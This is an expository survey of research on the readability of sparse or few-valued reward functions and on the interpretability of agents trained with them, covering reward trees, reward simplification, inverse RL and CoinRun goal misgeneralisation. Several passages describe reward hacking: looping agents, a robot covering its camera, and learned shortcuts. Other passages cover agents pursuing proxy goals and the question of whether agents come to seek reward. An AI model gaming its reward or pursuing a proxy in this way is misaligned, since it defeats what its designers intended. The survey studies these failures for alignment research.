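Before training an agent, a designer may want to check that the reward function describes the right goal. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that this may be easier than checking the agent, because a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. They borrow the example of a passenger in an unfamiliar city, who can't predict the driver's next turn but can predict that the car will arrive at the airport.

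Sparse and few-valued rewards look easier to check because they have fewer nonzero or distinct values. The corridor has eight combinations of cell and action, and only one has a nonzero reward. Shaping the reward with minus the distance to the goal as the potential makes all eight rewards nonzero and different from each other, although the ranking of policies stays the same. Having fewer values to read makes it easier to tell what the agent gets in each situation, but not necessarily to predict which behaviour will get the most reward, because that depends on how the rewards add up over an episode.

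### Rewarding only a few states

In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) look for rewards that are sparse enough to read but still let an agent learn quickly. Their method, EXPRD, is for a designer who already knows the original reward and its best policy. The new reward can be nonzero only in the goal states and at most B other states, and it must keep a target policy optimal. In every state, the target action's expected return must exceed that of each wrong action by at least a certain margin. This margin is the expected return that the least harmful mistake in that state would lose under the original reward.

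Among the rewards that meet these conditions, EXPRD picks the one that makes good actions stand out soonest. For each wrong action, it calculates how much better the target action is if the agent counts only the next few rewards. If this is less than the true difference in value under the original reward, the shortfall counts against the new reward. The experiments added up the shortfalls for agents looking 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead.

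In the first cell of the corridor, for example, moving forward is worth 0.073 more than standing still. An agent that looks one step ahead gets 0 either way, so the shortfall is 0.073. A penalty of 0.073 for standing still there would remove the shortfall. Shaping with the optimal values would remove every shortfall in the corridor, but it needs a nonzero reward in all four cells.

A standard optimiser can find the best rewards for a given set of states. EXPRD chooses the states by starting with only the goal and repeatedly adding the state that most reduces the shortfalls.

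Devidze and colleagues tested EXPRD on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The original reward was 10 for a final move from the goal cell and 0 otherwise, and one action in ten went wrong at random. They trained Q-learning agents on each designed reward and measured the return under the original reward, averaged over 40 runs. With five rewarded states besides the goal, agents learned quickly. Three states selected by EXPRD worked about as well as five that the researchers marked as important, such as the entrances to rooms.

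A simpler, hand-made reward used the same five marked states and gave 1 for the right action in each and −1 for any other. It led the agents to worse policies. The most likely cause is a loop, as with the bicycle. An agent that steps back and forth through a doorway gets 1 on every other step if there are no random errors. At γ = 0.95, repeating this forever is worth about 10.3, more than the 10 for reaching the goal. The problem disappeared when EXPRD set the rewards for these five states.

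The misleading reward is easier to describe because it has only four values (10, 1, 0 and −1). EXPRD can give each action in a rewarded state any value between −10 and 10. With four actions in each of five states and the goal, a reader may face 24 different numbers, though full shaping could need 196. Devidze and colleagues use sparsity as a proxy for readability. They compared coloured maps of the rewards but did not ask other people to read them.

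In a later method, Devidze and colleagues let the reward change as the agent learns. At each update, the method chooses the reward that would most improve the agent's current policy, using a structure that limits how many numbers define the reward. In one grid, all cells in a block share the same reward for each action, so nine blocks and the goal, with four actions each, need at most 40 numbers. Agents learned faster than with EXPRD, especially when they started with different bad habits. But a map of the reward is accurate only until the next update, so anyone checking the rewards would have to read them again after each one.

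### Simplifying an existing reward

Jenner and Gleave start from a finished reward function, which may be a neural network trained on people's judgements, and look for an equivalent that is easier to read. They don't need to know the best policy. Their program adds shaping rewards, which don't change the ranking of policies, and uses gradient descent to find the shaping potential that makes the result simplest. One measure of simplicity is the average absolute value of the rewards, which is meant to favour sparse rewards. Another is the average change from one reward to the next, which favours smooth ones. The program doesn't count the nonzero rewards because gradient descent can't reduce a count and a noisy learned reward is almost never exactly zero.

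Average size and sparsity can disagree, as they do in the corridor.

| Version of the corridor's reward | Nonzero rewards | Distinct values | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 of 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Potential: minus the distance to the goal | 8 of 8 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Potential: the optimal values | 4 of 8 | 5 | 0.34 |

The last version has a smaller total size than the plain one, although it has more nonzero rewards and more distinct values. It is still fairly easy to read, because each nonzero number is what the agent loses by wasting a step in that cell.

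Jenner and Gleave tested the method on 10 × 10 grids. They took a reward of 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere and disguised it with three different potentials, one of them random. With either measure, the method recovered something close to the original reward. It also recovered most of a dense reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy even after simplification. In Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, Jenner and Gleave found that the simplified rewards were clearer but still noisy. When they disguised the true reward with simple potentials, they recovered it without noise, so the remaining noise in the learned rewards probably comes from real errors. Smoothing that noise away would make the rewards easier to read, but it would hide errors that someone checking them needs to see.

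Jenner and Gleave judged readability themselves by looking at heat maps and graphs. They think a reward doesn't have to be sparse to be readable, because a dense reward with one value in one region and another elsewhere can also be easy to understand. But they didn't test a measure based on the number of distinct values.

### Reward trees

A reward tree limits the number of reward values. It sorts each situation with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain altitude. All situations that reach the same leaf get the same reward, so a tree with nine leaves has at most nine reward values, though the reward can still be dense.

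Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn such trees from comparisons between pairs of episodes. Their program gives each episode a score that fits the comparisons and spreads it evenly over the episode's steps. It then adds questions to the tree that separate high scores from low ones, and prunes the tree, penalizing each remaining leaf. A leaf's reward is the average score of the steps that fall into it. If a leaf contains four steps from an episode with a score of 1 per step and 12 from an episode with 0.25 per step, its reward is (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.25)/16 ≈ 0.44.

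With about 600 comparisons generated from each task's standard reward, agents trained on the trees did as well as those trained on the standard reward in two of four tasks and slightly worse in the other two. When 62 people made the comparisons instead, the agents did well in two tasks and failed in two.

In one of the failures, a simulated car sometimes drove to its goal and sometimes made no move towards it. The tree gave its highest reward close to the goal, as intended, but it also penalised the car for leaving a narrow strip and, within that strip, rewarded it for facing away from the goal. In the training examples, the car always started facing right, and most of the successful ones showed it driving straight ahead. The tree's rewards reflected this coincidence as well as the intended goal. Bewley and Lecue found the mistake by reading the tree, but only after seeing the agent fail.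 The 62 participants compared behaviours and did not judge the trees.

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) compared trees with neural networks on three simulated tasks: following another jet, chasing one that turns at random, and landing. They used formulas in place of expert pilots to generate 1,000 comparisons per run. The table shows the median loss over ten runs. A loss of 0 means the agent did as well as one trained directly on the formula, and 1 means it did no better than random control.

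| Task | Neural network | Tree | Tree with an older rule for choosing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

In the better trees, each question was chosen to reduce the number of comparisons the tree got wrong. These trees still did slightly worse than the networks on every task. They had about 20 leaves. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiments, describes trees of that size as small enough to interpret as a whole.

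Bewley and colleagues examined the most successful tree for Chase, which had 17 leaves. It correctly gave a low reward below an altitude of 50. But the formula favoured a distance of 20 from the other jet, and the tree had no split below a distance of 43.3. One leaf had a suspiciously high reward that came from a single step of one flight. They could also trace the low reward for flying too low to four flights and the comparisons behind it.

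No pilots took part, and the researchers knew the correct formula, so they knew what to look for. The formula for Chase was

−(|distance − 20| + 10 × aiming error + 5 × roll + 100 if the altitude is below 50)

This reward is dense and can take infinitely many values, but it is arguably easier to read than a tree with 17 leaves. A tree can only approximate a slope with steps, so it may need many leaves to replace one term of the formula. This could explain why the trees did worst on Follow, where the formula was a plain weighted sum. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees come closer to networks when the true reward is less linear, but they didn't test this separately. In practice, the designer doesn't have the formula, so the realistic alternative to a tree is usually a network that nobody can read.

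### Trees that work on images

Those trees split on ready-made quantities such as altitude. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replace each split with a small trainable function that can take an image as input and gives the probabilities of going left and right. The tree can then output a soft reward, which averages the rewards of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, or a hard reward, which uses only the most probable leaf. If two leaves with rewards of 0 and 3 have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the soft reward is 1.2 and the hard reward is 0. Only the hard reward takes few values and lets a reader trace each output to a single path through the tree.

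Kalra and Brown tested this on grids where each cell shows a handwritten digit and the true reward is that digit. Some trees restricted each leaf to a list of allowed values, while others let it take any value between a minimum and a maximum. The table shows the agents' return as a share of the best possible return.

| Digits | Listed values, hard | Any value in the range, hard | Any value in the range, soft | Neural network |
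|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 71.7% | 95.3% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 79.6% | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.7% |

The tree with listed values did worse because, in training, its leaves all settled on 0 or 3 and none on 1 or 2. Having only four values was not the problem, since the true reward for the digits 0 to 3 has exactly four values, and the hard tree that scored 95.3 per cent had only four leaves.

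The size of the tree mattered more for readability. Three questions were enough to sort the digits 0 to 3, and maps of the pixels that affected each question showed recognisable parts of digits. The tree for 0 to 9 had 15 questions, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell how it sorted the images.

A small tree also revealed a fault that ordinary testing would have missed. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The true reward was 1 while the pole stayed nearly upright and the cart stayed on the track, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart left the track. Maps of the tree's three branching rules showed that it relied on the pole's angle and had no clear limit on the cart's position. Agents trained on the hard reward got a perfect 200 in the usual test, but when the cart started at the edge of the track, they averaged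 7.7, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward.

Kalra and Brown could see the fault before training an agent, but they knew the true reward and had expected the biased data to cause problems. They found the same fault in a neural network reward only by training agents and testing them at the edge.

On two Atari games, the results were less clear. The tree for Breakout rewarded screens with missing bricks instead of the moment when the ball hits one. The tree for Beam Rider gave no reward for the yellow flash that marks a destroyed enemy, perhaps because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Kalra and Brown conclude that soft rewards train better agents in complex games but are harder to read, and they suspect that hard rewards are too sparse. The evidence for this trade-off is weak because they trained two versions of the tree for each game, and agents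 trained on the soft reward had the higher average score in only two of the four comparisons. Scores also varied greatly between runs.

### Simple values with a hidden rule

A reward of 1 or 0 can still come from a rule that nobody understands. Michaud and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the reward in a small grid, where the agent gets 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise, from the images before and after each move. They then computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The output depended almost entirely on the image after the move, although the true rule also depends on the earlier image, which shows where the goal is.

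The researchers guessed that the network had learned the shortcut of outputting 1 whenever no goal block is visible. This works in normal play because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Tests on hand-made images confirmed the guess. The output was close to 1 when they removed the block, close to 0 with two blocks and the agent on one of them, and well below 0 with many blocks. If the grid had contained an object that deletes all goal blocks, this reward would have led the agent to it.

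On ordinary images, the learned reward had almost the same two values as the true reward, so a list of its values would not have revealed the shortcut. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the intended reward also had only two values (1 for scoring and 0 otherwise), a similar network relied mostly on the score display.

Saliency maps are also limited because they treat every change in the output as important. Multiplying all outputs by 100 does not change the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the two best states may change it even if the outputs barely change. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal to the grid, the learned reward had very different values from the true reward, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true one.

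Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues developed reward machines, which represent the rule explicitly as a diagram with a few internal states. Events in the environment trigger moves between states, and each move can give a reward. For a task with a key and a door, the states could be "no key", "has key" and "finished", with a reward of 1 for the move to "finished" and 0 for all others. The diagram stays the same size however large the building is. Because a reward machine has a memory, it can also cover tasks that depend on what happened earlier, such as going all the way round a grid in either direction.

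Devidze and colleagues mention such structures as a source of sparse rewards and consider them complementary to EXPRD. But a readable diagram covers only part of the rule. If a neural network decides from a camera image whether the robot has the key, that network can contain the same kind of shortcut as in the grid.

### What people can tell from the numbers

The researchers in these studies of sparse rewards, trees and saliency maps judged readability themselves, usually knowing the true reward. Testing readability properly would mean giving other people a reward function and checking what they can work out from it. Bewley and colleagues cite one study that comes closer to this, in which Sanneman and Shah (2022) used human-oriented measures to compare ways of explaining rewards.

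Experiments with Hungry-Thirsty provide some indirect evidence. A reward function for that task is only four numbers with no hidden rule, yet practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' study often picked the worse of two reward functions when they were shown only the numbers. Experts in Booth and colleagues' study had similar trouble with reward functions they had written themselves.

These readers lacked the total reward for whole behaviours. The reward function that made it best to drink forever looks sensible as a list, and its flaw becomes obvious only when one adds up the rewards over many steps.

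## Is an agent trained on few reward values easier to interpret?

A reward function describes what the designer asked for. The trained agent is a separate object, usually a neural network with many weights. Understanding the agent can mean predicting its next action, inferring its goal (which helps predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations), or knowing how it computes an action from an image.

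An agent's behavior can be easy to predict even when it is hard to tell what the agent is aiming for or how its network works. Anyone who has watched the trained corridor agent can predict that it will step forward. But the goal is always at the end of the corridor, so an observer can't tell whether the agent is heading for the goal or would move forward anywhere. Watching its steps also doesn't show how its network works.

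### When only one cell has a reward

Using few reward values could help most with inferring the agent's goal. Suppose an agent in a row of five cells can step left, step right or stay, and after each action it receives the reward of the cell it is in. If an observer knows that one cell has a reward of 1 and the others 0, there are only five possible reward functions. When a competent agent walks from the first cell to the third and stays there, only the function that gives the third cell a reward of 1 fits its behavior.

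If any number of cells may have a reward of 1, there are 32 possible reward functions, and 13 of them make this behaviour optimal. For example, the fourth cell might be just as good as the third, or all five rewards might be 0, so that any behaviour is optimal. If each cell can have any real number as its reward, infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour. Restricting the rewards to two values therefore narrows the possibilities, but much less than knowing that only one cell has a reward.

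In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the single-cell assumption to test whether a policy on a small grid had a goal. They compared how probable its path would be if it were heading for one of the cells and if it had no goal. When a policy reached the goal wherever it was, its path was hundreds of millions of times more probable if it was heading for a cell than if it had no goal. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had a 7 per cent probability of being goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where it is also hard to list the possible goals.

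### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, but more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which it may do because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

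Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly how much remains unknown when an agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and α the weight of the bonus. For any choice of a number v(s) for each state, the reward

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

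leads to the same policy, and no other rewards do. The terms with v are potential shaping, with −v as the potential. In the corridor, there are eight rewards to find, one for each action in each of the four cells. The policy supplies only one independent probability per cell, so four numbers remain free.

Knowing that every reward is 0 or 1 removes this freedom in the corridor. With γ = 0.9, a potential of Φ adds −0.1Φ to the reward for standing still, so each cell's potential must be 0 or −10. Neighbouring cells must have equal potentials, because otherwise the step between them would earn 10 or −9. If all four potentials were −10, the last step would earn 11. All four must therefore be 0, so only the original reward function fits. If 11 were also a possible value, a second reward function would fit, with 11 for the last step and 1 for all other actions.

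This is an advantage of a short list of values, but the calculation works only if the observer knows the list, the entropy weight and the exact probability of every action, and the agent is optimal.

Shehab and colleagues use other assumptions about simplicity. For rewards that change over time, they look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible. Neither assumption limits the number of distinct reward values. Any such assumption can mislead, because an observer who assumes a simple reward will infer the wrong one if the true reward is complicated.

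More varied observations can narrow the possibilities without such an assumption. Shaping the corridor's reward with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives −2 for the step into the goal and −0.3 for standing still just before it. At γ = 0.9, standing there forever has a return of −3, so the agent takes the last step. At γ = 0.5, the return is only −0.6, so the agent stops short of the goal. Under the plain reward, it goes to the goal at both discount factors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that rewards that look the same at one discount factor can have different optimal policies at another.

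Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent's policy at two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to an added constant, however many values the reward takes. But Skalse and colleagues show that a reward inferred in a single environment can be almost arbitrary for actions that have different effects in another, if rewards may depend on the next state.

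### Why behaviour may not reveal the number of values

Suppose a task never ends, and its reward function has a thousand values and makes one action best in each state. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other has the same optimal policy. Two optimal agents, one trained on each reward, would behave identically, so neither would be easier to predict.

Real agents are not perfect, but they can come close to this situation. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that rotates a crystal to a target orientation. One reward depended on the direction and size of each rotation, while the other was −1 for every step. Both gave 100 for reaching the target. Over five runs, agents learned more slowly with the simpler reward but performed equally well by the end of training. They may still have behaved differently,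 since two agents can reach the target by different routes.

### CoinRun agents that ignore the coin

A simple reward can also leave the agent's goal ambiguous. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for reaching the coin, so the reward is sparse and takes only two values.

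Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline that kept moving right and jumped at random.

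During training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level. An observer who knew the reward function would probably have guessed the wrong goal, and watching the agent in those levels would not have corrected the mistake. Extra reward values would not have helped either. For example, a penalty for reaching the end without the coin would never have applied in training.

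Training on more varied levels helped. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for an agent to learn to find it anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why such levels can have too little influence if they are rare. An agent that always runs right might pick up a randomly placed coin by accident half the time. If 2 per cent of levels have such a coin, the agent misses it in only 1 per cent of all levels, so its average return is nearly perfect. The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best possible return in any level, instead of maximising the average return. A level where the agent misses the coin then matters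 however rare it is. Agents trained this way were more robust but sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

Sparse rewards might even encourage the wrong goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When later placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn as a goal partly because keys came more often than rewards. They used only one reward function in this game, so the experiment can't show whether a denser one would have prevented the problem.

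### Does the reward become the agent's goal?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that people shouldn't expect a trained agent to pursue reward. In a policy-gradient method, reward strengthens the computations behind the actions that led to it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid implying that the agent must want it.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to put it away. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it won't necessarily try to press the button, because no earlier update strengthened that behaviour.

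Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. The CoinRun agents fit this argument, since moving right always accompanied the reward. But they don't rule out that an agent could come to seek reward, which Turner accepts is possible.

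A commenter on the essay objects that a sophisticated agent would earn more by choosing whatever it expected to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour reward-seeking over time. This objection applies whenever reward doesn't match task completion during training, as with the cleaning robot that covers its camera. If the two always match, both kinds of agent earn the same.

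Critics also argue that whether an agent seeks reward depends largely on the algorithm. An agent that plans with an explicit model of its reward does search for reward, and Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods without such a model. But a network trained with these methods can also learn to plan internally, so knowing the algorithm may not be enough to determine what the agent pursues. Language models are another difficult case because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The essay reached no conclusion about them, and Turner has since said that this earlier training makes reward-seeking more likely than the essay assumed.

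If Turner's account is right, an observer can learn from a short list of reward values what training strengthened, but not which of the accompanying behaviours the agent learned. If capable agents instead come to seek reward, a readable reward function would be a better guide to their behaviour, including their attempts to earn reward in unintended ways.

### What researchers have found inside trained agents

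Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been during training, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right, so even a two-valued reward had produced two different proxies in one agent.

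In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied how another CoinRun agent processed images. They found parts of the network that responded to coins, enemies and obstacles, and made the agent blind to particular hazards by editing its weights. They also trained agents on different numbers of levels and found that more varied training produced more interpretable features. All of these agents had the same reward, so the reward did not cause the difference in interpretability.

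In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent from earlier work on goal misgeneralisation. Its only reward came from reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner of the maze in training. When they moved the cheese, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity in these channels. The agent had therefore learned several goals from one simple reward, and which goal it pursued depended on the situation.

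Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, has only a few reward values, but its reward is not sparse because the agent receives a small penalty for every step. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a specific fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict which way the agent planned to move and push boxes. The researchers could also change the agent's actions by altering its internal plan.

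These studies show that people can find meaningful structure in agents trained on simple rewards, but they don't establish that the simple rewards caused it, because none compared the agent with one trained on a many-valued reward for the same task. The games and network designs also differ too much for a comparison between studies.

Agents trained on many reward values can have fairly simple policies too. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) converts policies into Python programs, then measures the programs' size and how long they take to choose an action. On Lunar Lander, where rewards vary continuously, policies could become simpler up to a point without earning less reward. These measures are easy to repeat, but people may not understand a program just because it is short.

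### A direct test

A brief search found no experiment that varies only the number of reward values and measures how interpretable the resulting agents are. Kalra and Brown's comparison of reward trees comes closest, but they judged the readability of the reward functions, not of the agents.

A direct test could use mazes with the goal in a different place each time. It would need to separate the effect of the number of reward values from the effect of sparsity. The four rewards below do this for γ = 0.9. The goal square has a random shade in each episode, and all agents can see it.

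| | Two values | Many values |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Between 0.5 and 1.5 at the goal, depending on its shade, and 0 elsewhere |
| Dense | 0 at the goal, −0.1 elsewhere | The sparse two-valued reward plus potential shaping by distance |

The quickest route to the goal is optimal under all four rewards. Both sparse rewards average 1 at the goal, and the agent can't influence the shade. The dense rewards only add potential shaping to the sparse two-valued one, so every action's advantage stays the same. The experimenters should switch off automatic normalisation, which would divide the four rewards by different numbers. They could then vary the number of shades from 2 to 256, and round the shaping potential with varying coarseness, to see whether any effect grows with the number of values.

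Jenner and Gleave warn that equivalent rewards can still lead a learning algorithm to different policies, so matching the optimal policies isn't enough. The experimenters could train each agent until it reached the goal in, say, 95 per cent of new mazes, and check that the agents' routes were about equally long. They would need many agents per reward, because even agents trained on the same reward can differ. They should also try more than one network design. In *MDP Playground* (2019), a testbed that lets researchers set the sparsity of rewards, a larger number of rewarding states seemed to help one algorithm but hurt a version of it with memory.

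To measure prediction, the experimenters would show some episodes to people who didn't know the reward and ask them to predict the agent's route in new mazes. To measure goal inference, they would ask the same people to choose between possible goals, such as the goal square, its colour or a part of the maze, and check the answers in mazes where these were in different places. They could also use linear probes to try to read the position of the goal and the agent's next few moves from the network's activity. Because a probe can find information that the agent doesn't use, they would then change the activity that the probes relied on and see whether the agent's route changed as expected.

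If agents trained on two values were easier to interpret in both rows of the table, that would be good evidence that the number of values matters. If the difference appeared only between the rows, sparsity would be the more likely cause. Training half of the agents with the goal always in the same corner, as in the first CoinRun experiments, would also show how large the effect of reward values is compared with the effect of varied training.
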